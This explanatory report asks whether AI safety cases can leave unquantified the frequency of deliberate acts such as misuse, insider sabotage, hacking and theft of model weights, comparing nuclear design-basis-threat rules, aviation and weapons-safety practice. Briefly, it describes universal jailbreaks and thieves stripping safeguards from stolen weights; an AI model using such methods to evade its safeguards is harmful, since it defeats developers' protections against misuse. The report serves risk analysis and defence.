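# Can an AI safety case leave the risk of misuse, sabotage and theft without a number?

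## Safety cases and the deliberate acts they must cover

A safety case explains, with evidence for each step, why a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and the car industry write them, usually before a large decision such as whether to build a plant or put a vehicle on the road, and a regulator or an independent reviewer then looks for flaws. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Since 2024 researchers have been adapting it to the most capable AI models, and the developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their safety policies.

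Older industries wrote safety cases mostly with accidents in mind. Much of the danger from an advanced AI model comes from people who intend harm, such as an employee who tampers with it, a hacker who breaks in, a customer who wants help with a weapon, or a thief who copies it. Engineers know roughly how often a pump breaks, but nobody has comparable records of how often people attempt these acts. This report examines whether a safety case can do without a numerical estimate of that frequency.

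### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. A developer might want to claim, for example, that "this model's weights are adequately protected". The weights are the numbers that make a model work, and anyone with a full copy and enough computers can run the model.

"Adequately" is too vague to argue about, so the developer first makes a specific claim, such as that a criminal gang with the help of one bribed employee cannot copy the weights. The developer then breaks this claim into smaller ones that would together make it true: every copy sits on servers the developer knows about, no employee can export a copy alone, and sending a copy out over the network would take long enough for staff to notice and cut the connection. The developer supports each smaller claim with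 evidence such as an inventory of servers, records of who holds which permissions, and a report from a team hired to try to break in. Finally, the developer states the scope and its assumptions, here that the hardware supplier is honest, the list of permissions is current, and the attacker is not a foreign intelligence service. If the developer moves the model to a partner's data centre, the case no longer applies and somebody has to write a new one.

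There is no probability anywhere in that example, and a reader might find it convincing all the same.

Buhl and colleagues also require the conclusion to be about an outcome, namely that the system is safe enough. Showing that the design follows a standard or that the developer ran the best available tests is not sufficient. A developer who relies on a rule must also explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable.

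### How AI safety cases depart from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, compared about a dozen documents on AI safety cases with the practice those documents claim to borrow, and found large differences. Engineers start a safety case at the design stage and maintain it until they scrap the system, whereas most AI work concerns release, when a developer tests a finished model and argues from the results. The researchers give the example of an aeroplane, which is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development. Test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument that it is safe.

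They also object to evidence without argument. One published template for cyberattack risk puts evidence directly beneath the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, with no reasoning to connect the two. The equivalent mistake in the weights example would be to attach the break-in team's report to the top claim without explaining why that team is a fair stand-in for a criminal gang.

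Their third complaint bears most directly on deliberate acts. Safety cases and security cases developed separately, and Feakins and colleagues think that an idea like a "national security safety case" would surprise a safety engineer. This history is fair, but the two fields had begun to come together well before anyone wrote a safety case for a chatbot. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, called the separation increasingly untenable and used structured safety cases to work out how an attack would affect an existing argument. If someone can reprogram a safety system from outside, the old calculations of how often it breaks down are irrelevant.

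Feakins and colleagues note that most AI safety cases are qualitative and that both communities accept qualitative argument. They do not object to the lack of numbers in itself.

### How accident risk gets its numbers

Safety engineers define risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. For accidents, they can often estimate both. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) describes the method. Analysts pick an outcome they want to prevent, such as damage to the reactor core, and list the events that could start a chain leading to it, such as a broken cooling pipe. They estimate how often each starting event happens, work out which further failures would have to follow, and multiply the starting event's frequency by the probability of those failures. They then add the frequencies of all the chains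 that lead to the outcome to get its total frequency.

The component figures come from operating records. *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023) used failure reports from 1998 to 2022 covering 7,907 motor-operated valves at American nuclear plants. It cites an industry-wide estimate that the less frequently used valves have a 6.4 in 10,000 chance of failing to open or close on demand, with a 90% range from about 1.4 to 14.3 in 10,000.

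Suppose, then, that a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 years (an invented figure) and that the plant needs at least one of two such valves to open afterwards. If the valves fail independently, both fail about 4 times in 10 million, and the whole sequence happens about 4 times in 10 billion years of operation. The assumption of independence is the weak point. The NRC notes that analysts pay particular attention to problems that can disable more than one component at once, because a single shared fault would make the calculated probability far too low. Analysts also report a spread of outcomes rather than a single figure, and the uncertainty grows as they move from damage inside the reactor to illness and economic loss outside it.

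### Four kinds of deliberate act

The acts differ in who commits them, what access that person starts with and what counts as success.

| Act | Who acts | Access at the start | What success looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider sabotage | An employee, contractor or other authorised person, willing or coerced | Valid credentials, knowledge of the system, perhaps a key to the building | The model, its safeguards or the equipment around it no longer work as intended, ideally without anyone noticing |
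| Outside attack | A hacker, criminal group or state service | None, until they break in | Control of the system, or disruption of it |
| Misuse | A user who means to cause harm | The same as any other customer | The model gives help that makes the harm possible or worse |
| Model theft | An insider, an outsider or both together | Either of the above | A working copy of the weights outside the developer's control |

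The rows overlap. Theft is defined by what the attacker takes, so it is usually also an outside attack or an abuse of inside access. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) includes the case of an insider who works with outsiders to modify a model. One act can also make another possible. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that a thief who holds the weights can remove the safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version. The developer's filters and account bans would not prevent misuse of that version.

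It is easy to miss that a safety case about misuse alone also depends on preventing theft. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) set out a nested argument that an AI assistant does not raise the risk of some large-scale harm above a threshold. One of its main claims is that the safeguards will stay in place for as long as the model is in use. A successful theft would make that claim false, however good the evidence for the others.

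### Why an attacker differs from a failing valve

A valve is no more likely to jam on the day the backup pump is out for repair, but an attacker can wait for that day. An attacker can also disable both valves in one visit. The figure of 4 in 10 million for a double failure then no longer applies, and the risk depends on whether the attacker can reach the valve room.

Past experience is also a poorer guide, because people change their methods when they meet a defence. In *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), a monograph from the American research organisation RAND on how to divide counter-terrorism money between cities, Henry Willis and colleagues observe that spending money to protect New York might lead terrorists to choose a less protected place. Similarly, a better lock on one door may well lead a burglar to try another, even though it doesn't change how often the other locks fail.

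Clymer and colleagues warn that an AI model's safeguards can become less effective after release as the number of adversaries grows, even if the developer changes nothing. A "universal jailbreak", a way of rewording any question so that the model answers as if it had no restrictions, takes skill to discover but almost none to reuse.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This could mean that nobody has tried, that many attempts have failed, or that a theft succeeded and no one has noticed or admitted it. Zero valve failures over thousands of recorded demands would be far more informative, because the engineer knows the number of demands.

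### Three factors, any of which may be missing

Willis and colleagues define terrorism risk as the probability that an attack occurs, times the probability that an attack causes damage, times the expected damage when it does. With a yearly rate in place of the first probability, the formula covers acts that people attempt many times a year:

expected harm per year = attempt rate × chance of success × damage

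For rare events, the two versions give nearly the same result. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) apply the same structure to AI. They split the attempt rate into the number of people or groups who carry out this type of attack and the number of attempts each makes per year, and they split the chance of success into the steps an attacker must complete.

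This example uses invented numbers. Forty groups each make an attempt every two years, which is 20 attempts a year. Each must get in (a chance of 0.2), stay undetected (0.25) and finish the job (0.2), so 1 attempt in 100 succeeds. Each success causes $50 million in harm. Expected harm is 20 × 0.01 × $50 million, or $10 million a year.

If the attempt rate is unknown, the calculation still gives an expected harm of $500,000 per attempt. That is useful, but the yearly figure could be $1 million (2 attempts) or $100 million (200 attempts). In other cases, a different estimate is missing. A developer may see many suspicious requests in its logs but not have measured how hard its safeguards are to evade, so it can't estimate an attempt's chance of success. If a model is stolen, the damage may be impossible to estimate because it depends on whether the thief runs the copy privately or publishes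 it. All three situations are called "unquantified risk", but they need different remedies.

Counting attempts also requires defining an attempt. Clymer and colleagues count only cases where a novice, someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. If they had counted every alarming question typed into a chatbot, the attempt rate would be far higher and the success rate correspondingly lower, but the expected harm would be the same. So an attempt rate means little without the success rate for the same definition of an attempt.

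How much a missing attempt rate matters depends on the safety objective. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a probability of 1 in 10 million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. At 20 attempts a year, the developer would have to show that each attempt has less than about a 1 in 200 million chance of causing such an event. Testing alone could not establish this, because it would take some 600 million failed attempts in a row to support the claim with 95% confidence. The number of failed attempts needed rises in proportion to the attempt rate, so a developer with no estimate of that rate does not know what it has to show.

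### Likelihood of attack and confidence in the argument

Discussions of safety cases also use probability to express confidence in a claim, which is easy to confuse with the chance of an attack. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains this confidence with a weather forecaster who says that tomorrow will be sunny. If such forecasts have turned out wrong 1 time in 20, the forecaster can claim 95% confidence. That figure describes the forecasting and the reasons behind it, so the forecaster could have the same confidence in a forecast that itself contains a probability, such as a 30% chance of rain.

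A reviewer might be 95% confident that a criminal gang could not copy the weights. This does not mean that there is a 5% chance of theft this year, because the gang may never try, or a state service, which the claim did not cover, may steal the weights. For this reason, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, recommend writing a safety argument and, in a separate but linked document, an argument about how far to trust it.

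High confidence in a safety case is hard to reach even when there is no attacker's behaviour to estimate. Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in a seven-component fragment of a cyber-misuse case required about 99.3% confidence in each component, assuming the components are independent and all necessary. They suggest that supporting a claim with several separate arguments might help. A developer who omits the attempt rate because it is too uncertain still has to deal with uncertainty about the rest of the case.

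### The question and three answers

The top claim of a safety case is that the system is safe enough. If that means that expected harm or the yearly probability of disaster is below a stated figure, a developer cannot justify the claim without an attempt rate, unless the chance of success is so small that the risk would stay below the figure for any plausible number of attempts. If it means that a stated attacker would fail, the developer can argue the claim without knowing how often such attackers appear. People dispute whether the second claim is good enough to stand in for the first.

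One position is that a safety case can leave out the likelihood of an attack. Instead, a regulator describes the attacker that a facility must be able to defeat, and the operator has to show that its defences would hold. The nuclear industry calls this description a design basis threat.

Another option is to estimate the likelihood from data and expert judgement, even if only roughly. Murray and colleagues do this for cyberattacks, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) would encourage it more widely, drawing on five industries, including nuclear power and finance.

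The remaining position is to have the safety case estimate the chance and size of the harm per attempt, without estimating how many attempts there will be.

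## How nuclear regulators guard against sabotage without estimating its likelihood

Since 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has put numbers on the risk of accidents at nuclear power plants but has openly declined to do so for the risk of attack. Its 1986 safety goals limit a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident to 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. Americans then had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance a year of dying in an accident, so the limit was about 1 in 2 million a year. A second goal applies the same percentage to deaths from cancer.

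According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a document from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), engineers in the 1950s did not know enough to estimate how probable accidents were, so they assumed bad ones and designed plants to withstand them. There was no method for calculating the risk of a whole reactor until 1975. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, two official inquiries asked the NRC to state its goals explicitly.

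The commissioners left sabotage out of the goals, along with diversion, which is the theft of nuclear material by people who handle it. They wrote that there was "no basis" for measuring these risks, but promised to do everything needed to keep them at their present, very low, level. These statements are hard to reconcile, because without a measure nobody can show that a risk is very low or notice when it stops being low. The NRC did have a set of protections, and in practice its promise meant keeping them strong.

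### How the design basis threat works

Accident analysts estimate how often an accident will happen, but for sabotage the NRC instead describes the attackers a plant must prepare for. It calls this description the design basis threat and says it has been part of section 73.1 of its regulations since 1979. The version in force in July 2026, in *Purpose and scope* on the eCFR, the government's online edition of the rule, describes well-trained and dedicated attackers, possibly with military skills, who are willing to die and know enough to find the important equipment. They carry automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents, and they may come by land or water. They may attack as one group through one entrance, as several groups through several entrances, or as individuals spread around the site. Somebody inside helps them, perhaps by describing the layout, switching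 off alarms or joining the fight. The operator must also prepare for an internal threat, a truck bomb, a boat bomb and a cyber attack.

A second, nearly identical description covers theft. It matters mainly at sites that hold weapons-usable material, starting at about five kilograms of highly enriched uranium or two of plutonium. Both descriptions are public and cover the type of attacker a plant must defeat, but the NRC keeps the number of attackers and the weight of explosive in restricted documents.

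Section 73.55 requires power reactor operators to be able to detect an intruder, work out what the alarm means, put armed guards in the way and stop the attack, at any hour and against anything up to the described threat. Operators must also identify their "target sets", the combinations of equipment whose loss together would probably damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. The guards have to keep attackers from disabling all the equipment in any one set, but they do not have to hold every building.

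Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers who cut the outer fence set off an alarm at once and then need six minutes to get through the remaining doors to a pump room. If guards can reach positions covering that room in four minutes, the defence works with two minutes to spare. If the planners discover a second way in that takes only three minutes, the defence fails, and the operator has to add a door or move a guard post. Every quantity in the exercise is a distance, a thickness or a time that somebody can measure, and none is the yearly chance of an attack.

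The same arithmetic applies under section 73.100 (reproduced on the regulations website CustomsMobile), which lets an operator rely on police or other outside responders to fight attackers if its barriers delay the attackers until the responders arrive. If the police are 25 minutes away, the barriers must hold for at least 25 minutes.

When it amended the threat, the NRC (2007) explained that operators base their defensive strategy on it and carry the strategy out through written plans for physical security, contingencies and training. Inspectors check the plant against these plans, and mock attackers try to beat the guards. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC's security rules, compares the mock attacks to a sophisticated game of laser tag. The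 attackers win by "destroying" enough safety equipment to stop the core from being cooled.

An operator who passes has shown that an attacker with specified tools and a specified amount of inside help would fail at its site. The claim about the criminal gang and the model weights has the same form. A large difference is that the developer in that example chose its own attacker, while a nuclear operator has to accept the one the NRC gives it.

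### Attackers a plant does not have to defeat

The NRC's fixed description of the threat excludes war. Section 50.13, reproduced in FindLaw's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, does not require applicants to design against an attack by an enemy of the country, "whether a foreign government or other person". The rule dates from 1967, after an opponent of the Turkey Point plant in Florida argued that its design should account for an attack from Cuba. The regulator answered that defending the country was the job of the armed forces, not power companies.

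The words "or other person" make the boundary unclear. A terrorist group could easily count as an enemy of the United States, yet the design basis threat includes attackers willing to die in an assault on an American reactor. In practice, the NRC draws the line at what private guards can fight. The NRC's *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* (2009) explains that the threat excludes a hijacked airliner because a private security force with the weapons it may legally own cannot reasonably be expected to stop one, and because such an attack is in the nature of an act by an enemy of the state.

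Neither reason depends on how likely an attack is. The NRC gave them less than eight years after hijackers flew airliners into three buildings, so it almost certainly did not consider such an attack far-fetched. The boundary divides responsibility between the plant, which handles attacks that guards can stop, and the government, which handles the rest. This is a sensible division, but it doesn't establish how safe the plant is. The operator shows that one class of attacker would fail, and the air force and airport screeners deal with another, but nobody estimates the total risk that remains.

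### The same crash, by accident and on purpose

An airliner does the same damage to a wall whether or not the pilot meant to hit it, but the NRC uses different methods for the two cases. It estimates the likelihood of an accidental crash but not of a deliberate one.

The NRC's *Aircraft Hazards* (2010), a chapter of the manual reviewers use to assess licence applications, lets designers ignore aircraft accidents if the probability of one exposing the public to more than the guideline dose is below about 1 in 10 million per year. It also accepts an estimate of about 1 in a million where rigorous analysis with realistic assumptions shows that the probability could be lower.

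Many sites pass without a calculation because they are far from air traffic. A plant between 5 and 10 miles from an airport passes the airport test if the yearly number of take-offs and landings is below 500 times the square of the distance in miles. At 8 miles, the limit is 32,000. The plant must also be at least 5 miles from military training routes, with some exceptions for busy routes, and at least 2 miles from the edge of an airway.

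A plant that fails one of these tests has to work out a figure. For an airway passing overhead, one accepted formula is:

chance of a hit per year = crash rate per mile flown × flights per year × area of the plant ÷ width of the airway

For commercial aircraft, reviewers have used a crash rate of 4 in 10 billion per mile. If an airway 10 miles wide has 20,000 flights a year and a plant has an effective area of 0.02 square miles (all three figures are invented), the chance of a hit is about 1 in 60 million per year, and the plant passes. With ten times the traffic it would fail, and the designer would have to either refine the estimate or choose a design-basis aircraft, with a stated weight and speed, and show that the reactor could still shut down safely after the impact.

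The formula's crash rate comes from accidents, and dividing by the width of the airway assumes that a falling aircraft is as likely to land in one place as another. Both terms are meaningless if a hijacker steers for the reactor, and the formula would still give 1 in 60 million on the day of the attack.

In 2009 the NRC wrote a separate rule for deliberate aircraft impacts, section 50.150, which contains no probability. It applies to new reactors and requires the designer to assume that the aircraft hits. The NRC specifies a large airliner of the kind that flies long domestic routes, carrying its usual load of fuel, at a speed and angle that either a skilled or an unskilled pilot could manage close to the ground. Restricted guidance supplies the details, including how the force on the building changes during the impact.

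The designer analyzes the structural damage, the shock and vibration, and the fire, and must then add features until the analysis shows that the plant meets two conditions with less need for action by its operators. The first is that the core stays cooled or the containment, the building around the reactor that holds in radioactive material, stays intact. The second is that the spent fuel stays cooled or its pool stays intact. The NRC's examples of such features include thick reinforced concrete, backup systems placed far apart and varied power supplies.

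The NRC chose the aircraft after looking at those used on September 11 and consulting the defence and homeland security departments. It then decided that the choice "will not be linked to threat assessments", so the thickness of the wall would not change if intelligence agencies doubled or halved their estimate of the danger.

The requirement is less strict than it sounds, because the NRC classed a deliberate impact as beyond the events a plant must withstand to get a licence. Designers can therefore use realistic assumptions instead of the cautious ones normally required. The NRC also did not apply the requirement to existing reactors, which rely on a different rule that requires every plant to prepare for losing large areas to fire or explosion from any cause.

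### Why the NRC thinks it can do without the number

The oldest reason for not estimating the likelihood of sabotage is that nobody has usable data. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2002) explains this reason most fully. It concerned a proposed storage site for spent fuel on a Goshute reservation in Utah. The state wanted the environmental review to assume an airliner attack and examine the consequences. The commissioners refused, partly because the likelihood of such an attack was "impossible to quantify". They said that geology and weather records allow reasonable predictions of earthquakes and storms at a given site, but that they knew of no similar principles for terrorism, which comes "in innumerable forms and at unexpected times and places".

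This is persuasive about a single site in a single year, but less so as a claim that likelihood plays no part, because the design basis threat itself depends on a judgement of what is plausible. The description includes a determined squad with a truck bomb but not an armoured column. The exemption for acts of war explains why the column is left out, but not why the squad has its particular weapons and one or more inside helpers rather than something weaker. The NRC also reviews the threat regularly and revises it when the "threat environment" changes, which it could not do without some view of what attackers are likely to try. The regulator therefore judges likelihood, without a number, when it writes the description, and the operator does not have to consider it after that.

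Attackers can also adapt. If an operator estimated that 90% of attackers would come through the main gate and placed its guards accordingly, an attacker who found out would choose another way in, and the estimate would be wrong. The design basis threat avoids this problem by requiring a defence that works against every listed method of attack, including several used at once. Secrecy is another reason not to estimate the likelihood of sabotage. The commissioners argued in 2002 that a meaningful public analysis of terrorism would have to discuss where plants are most vulnerable, and that as few people as possible should have this information.

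This is the strongest part of the NRC's case, but it supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. It shows that a defender should not allocate protection according to a forecast that an attacker can see and get around. It leaves open whether someone could roughly estimate how many attacks to expect without revealing where the guards are.

The NRC also considers the stakes high enough to justify protection whatever the likelihood of an attack. After September 11, while it was defending its refusal to analyse terrorism in the Utah review, it ordered security upgrades at other sites without waiting for an estimate of that likelihood. On 25 February 2002 it told the operators of all 104 licensed power reactors to add patrols, guards and barriers, and it later sent similar orders to fuel factories and storage sites.

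This reasoning works well when protection costs little compared with a reactor accident, but it becomes hard to defend when protection is expensive. The aircraft rule, section 50.150, is now the test case. The NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2026) ends the rule on 8 April 2027 unless the agency extends it, following a presidential order that agencies give many of their regulations an expiry date. Part of the NRC's reason is cost. In 2009 it expected the rule to apply to large reactors, whose heavy containments already gave good protection, so most of the expense would be analysis. Many of the designs now proposed are small reactors that may not need such a containment, and strengthening them against an airliner would cost much more.

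The NRC also argues that tighter airport security and hardened cockpit doors have made a deliberate impact "significantly less likely to occur". It gives no figure for how likely the attack was in 2009 or is now. It quantified the costs of the rule but never the benefits. The agency has promised a full cost-benefit analysis before it removes the rule, but the benefits will be difficult to estimate because the value of a stronger wall depends on how often someone will fly an aircraft into it. The decision not to estimate likelihood made the rule easy to adopt, but it has left the rule's defenders with little to weigh against its costs.

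The proposed replacements are also a poor match for the 2009 rule. The NRC notes that applicants must still assess aircraft hazards when they choose a site, but that review covers accidents, and a plant can pass it by being far from an airport, which would not deter a hijacker. The rule on large fires and explosions does cover deliberate impacts, but it concerns what plant staff do after the damage, whereas the 2009 rule was meant to get designers to prevent some of it.

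A fixed requirement is also convenient because an inspector can check it. The draft of the aircraft impact rule asked designers to avoid or reduce the effects of an impact "to the extent practicable". Commenters wanted firm criteria, and the NRC replaced the phrase with the two conditions about cooling and containment, because fixed criteria make the rule more stable and predictable. The applicant must keep the full assessment on file for inspectors, and failing to carry one out is a violation. The NRC may reject an analysis as technically unacceptable, but not merely because somebody could produce a more accurate one.

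An inspector can measure a wall's thickness but has no comparable way to check that the yearly probability of a successful attack is below 1 in a million. Two honest analysts could differ by a factor of a thousand in their estimates without either breaking a rule. A wall standard is therefore easier to enforce, but that doesn't show that the thickness it requires is the right one.

### Does accident analysis already cover sabotage?

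In its 1984 environmental statement for the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, the NRC gave another reason not to worry about lacking an estimate of the likelihood of sabotage. It argued that a saboteur could only start accident sequences that analysts had already studied. A broken pipe, for example, can lead to the same overheating of the core whether it was sabotaged or failed by accident. If that were right, the accident analysis would already include the risk of sabotage, and the gap in the safety goals would be small. Opponents of the plant sued, and in 1989 a federal appeals court accepted that the NRC could leave sabotage out of the statement because nobody had shown a way to analyse the risk meaningfully.

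Of the two claims, only the one about consequences mostly holds up. A reactor contains a fixed amount of radioactive material, which can escape in only a limited number of ways. Studies of severe accidents therefore give a fair idea of how bad a successful attack could be, although an attacker might deliberately choose the worst moment or block the emergency crews.

The claim about risk fails because the analysis treats failures as independent, and a saboteur can cause them together. In the earlier example, a broken pipe followed by two stuck valves had a probability of about 4 in 10 billion per year, which an analyst would reasonably put near the bottom of the list. If a saboteur managed the same sequence once in 10,000 years of operation (again an invented figure), it would happen 250,000 times as often as the accident analysis implies. An intelligent attacker might well pick the rare combinations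 that analysts have studied least, because engineers will also have protected against them least.

The NRC's advisers had seen the difficulty before the Limerick statement. In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, proposed trial safety goals that included a limit on how often a large part of the fuel melts. According to the NRC history, the committee doubted that anyone could show with very high confidence that the frequency was much below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, partly because of "sabotage, earthquakes, and other potential multiple failure scenarios". Like sabotage, an earthquake can affect both valves at once, but seismologists can say roughly how often the ground will shake, so earthquakes can be added to the calculation.

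The agency's security rules do not use the Limerick argument either, and they make the opposite assumption about the same plant. They use target sets because attackers can destroy several systems in one visit, and an operator that assumed the backup pump would probably survive would fail its first mock attack.

A plant can prepare for the damage from a large fire or explosion without predicting the attacker, because the same equipment helps whatever the cause. The NRC's requirement on large fires and explosions works this way. The NRC first imposed it by order in February 2002 and considers it necessary for adequate protection, the legal minimum for a licence, but has never classed the aircraft rule that way.

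A 2026 proposal relies much more heavily on accident analysis. The rules aim to prevent "radiological sabotage", which the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) defines as a deliberate act that could endanger the public through exposure to radiation. According to Lyman, the NRC has proposed a narrower definition, under which an attack that caused a meltdown as severe as the one at Three Mile Island would not count as radiological sabotage if the projected doses to the public stayed within acceptable limits. Lyman strongly opposes the change, but if his description is right, a plant's duty to resist attackers would depend on a calculation of what escapes from a damaged reactor, and that calculation would have to be reliable for deliberate damage.

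### British practice

Britain's regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, also assesses plants against separate principles for safety and security. Under the safety principles, the frequency of an accident helps decide how much protection a plant needs. The security principles, which date from 2017, cover theft and sabotage. They grade protection by the consequences of a successful attack, meaning the kind of material a thief could take or the amount of radiation a saboteur could release. Operators plan against a design basis threat that the government supplies and does not publish. As in the United States, nobody has to estimate how often such attacks will happen.

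American and British rules differ in who decides on the measures. The American rules prescribe many of them directly, including a minimum of ten armed responders in the 2009 version of section 73.55. The British principles set out the result the regulator wants. The operator chooses its own measures and submits a security plan for the regulator's approval, which must argue that the measures will achieve that result. A British security plan is therefore closer to a safety case than an American one, but it still contains no attack rate. The British approach is harder for the regulator's staff, who have to judge an argument, whereas an American inspector could often check compliance by counting guards.

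British engineers use rates for accidental aircraft crashes, even when they have little data. A study published by the Office for Nuclear Regulation examined crashes near airfields in Great Britain from 1979 to 2006. It found that accidents per flight had risen by 4.4% a year for light aircraft and 4.7% for helicopters. Larger transport aircraft had crashed so rarely that the statistics had little power to reveal a trend, but the analysts could still estimate a crash rate because they could count the flights that ended safely. A rate of sabotage can't be estimated the same way, because nobody has a count of the attackers who considered a nuclear plant and chose something else.

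## Protective features required in aviation, nuclear weapons, medical devices and industrial control

Aviation regulators, like those in nuclear power, put a number on accidents but not on attacks. So do the American departments that look after nuclear weapons. Medical device regulators and standards for industrial control systems mostly follow the same pattern, although a judgement of likelihood tends to come back at a later step. American chemical plants fit this pattern least well, because their accident rules don't require a probability either.

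### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) accident rule for large aeroplanes is section 25.1309 of its regulations. The version in force since September 2024, printed in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires every catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable" and not to result from a single failure. A catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill several people, usually because the aircraft is lost. In the accompanying FAA guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), "extremely improbable" means about 1 in a billion per flight hour. Failures that could kill a few people are allowed about once in 10 million flight hours.

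Aviation regulators based the permitted rate for each catastrophic failure on accident records. They had observed about one serious accident per million flight hours, attributed about a tenth of them to aircraft systems, and divided the resulting one per 10 million hours among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures per aircraft. This allows each failure about once per billion flight hours. If 2,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years (invented figures), a failure at that rate has roughly a one in six chance of ever happening to any of them.

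The calculation includes outside events such as gusts, lightning and bird strikes, but the guidance's definition of an external event excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts. A separate rule, section 25.795, covers some of those acts, and it requires specific features instead of setting probabilities. An older text of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Security considerations*, requires a flight deck door that withstands blows of 300 joules, about the energy of a 75-kilogram person running into it at 10 kilometres an hour. The door must also meet a standard grade of bulletproofing against small-arms fire. The FAA later extended these requirements to the walls around the door, and in 2023 it required new airliners to have a second barrier that can hold an intruder back for at least five seconds while the door is open.

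The Federal Register (2008) summarises the amendment that added protection against bombs. Larger aircraft must have a "least risk bomb location", a place where the crew can put a suspect device so that an explosion does the least damage to the parts that keep the aircraft flying. Designers must also keep duplicate flight systems apart by a distance that the rule calculates:

separation = 2 × √(hole area ÷ π)

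The required separation between two copies of a system depends on the largest fuselage opening the designer has to assume. That opening is at most 20 square feet, so the separation never needs to exceed about 5 feet. An engineer imagines a sphere with a diameter equal to the separation anywhere in the cabin or cargo hold and checks that it cannot touch both copies. This check requires no estimate of how often passengers bring bombs aboard. Its drawback is that the sphere's size is not based on the size of any particular bomb.

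The FAA requires protective features against accidents as well as attacks. Designers must assume that any single part will fail, however unlikely that is. The FAA exempts some evacuation equipment from the probability targets and requires particular features instead, because too many different circumstances can lead to an evacuation. It also considers it infeasible at present to calculate the probability of mistakes by pilots or mechanics. It asks applicants to show that a warning works, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. The FAA's refusal to put a number on sabotage looks less like a special excuse if it can't put one on honest mistakes either.

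A required protective feature can also help an attacker. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the flight deck and flew into a French mountainside, killing all 150 people on board. The door resisted intrusion as the rule intended. A safety case that cited the door as protection against hijackers would have been correct, but it would not have covered an insider already on the flight deck.

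### Electronic attacks on aircraft

The FAA has no general rule in force on hacking. Instead, it has attached "special conditions" to individual designs, 68 of them between 2013 and 2022. A recent set, published in the Federal Register as *Special Conditions* (2026), covers Honeywell's plan to connect previously isolated systems on the Boeing 757-200 to outside networks. The conditions contain no probability, but they require Honeywell to keep out unauthorised sources, identify and assess the threats, protect the aircraft from all adverse effects, and give the airline procedures for maintaining the protection.

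The FAA says that they provide a level of safety equivalent to its existing standards. This is hard to interpret, because the existing standard for a catastrophic failure is 1 in a billion per hour and nobody has worked out a corresponding figure for a hacking attack. Engineers also cannot prove that a design is protected from "all adverse effects". In practice, the FAA relies on its judgement instead of a number. According to *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), the applicant submits a risk assessment, FAA engineers review the design, and the applicant tests the protections on a prototype. The applicant must reduce any remaining risk to the FAA's satisfaction.

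GAO found that this process matched the federal and industry practices it had chosen as a benchmark, and it knew of no reported successful cyberattack on aircraft electronics. The absence of reported attacks is weak evidence that the protections work, for the same reason that the absence of reported model thefts is weak evidence that models are well protected. The special conditions have not attracted much criticism either. The FAA had published essentially the same conditions several times before without receiving a substantive comment.

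The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) would reintroduce likelihood by requiring applicants to assess how severe the effects of an attack would be and how likely somebody is to exploit each weakness. GAO still described this general rule as a proposal in July 2026. The FAA's explanation doesn't specify whether likelihood means the chance that somebody tries or the chance that an attempt succeeds. The proposal also excludes physical attacks, such as cutting wires or contaminating fuel, and leaves them to other agencies. Under this rule, a manufacturer would therefore have to plan for a hacker disabling a system but not for a corrupt mechanic disabling the same system.

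In February 2026, the FAA required locking features on the network connections of certain Bombardier aircraft, according to the National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026).

### Nuclear weapons

The American limits on accidental detonation are among the strictest numerical safety targets anywhere. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* lists three:

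- In normal conditions, the chance that a weapon detonates prematurely must not exceed 1 in a billion over its lifetime.
- In a plane crash, a fire or another abnormal event, the chance must not exceed 1 in a million per event.
- If the weapon's conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed 1 in a million.

Weapons engineers call these the Walske criteria, after Carl Walske, the defence official who issued them in 1968. The first is a total probability, but the second is a probability given that an accident has already happened, so a designer can meet it without knowing how often aircraft carrying weapons crash. A safety case for a deliberate act could likewise limit the probability of harm given an attempt, without estimating how often attempts happen.

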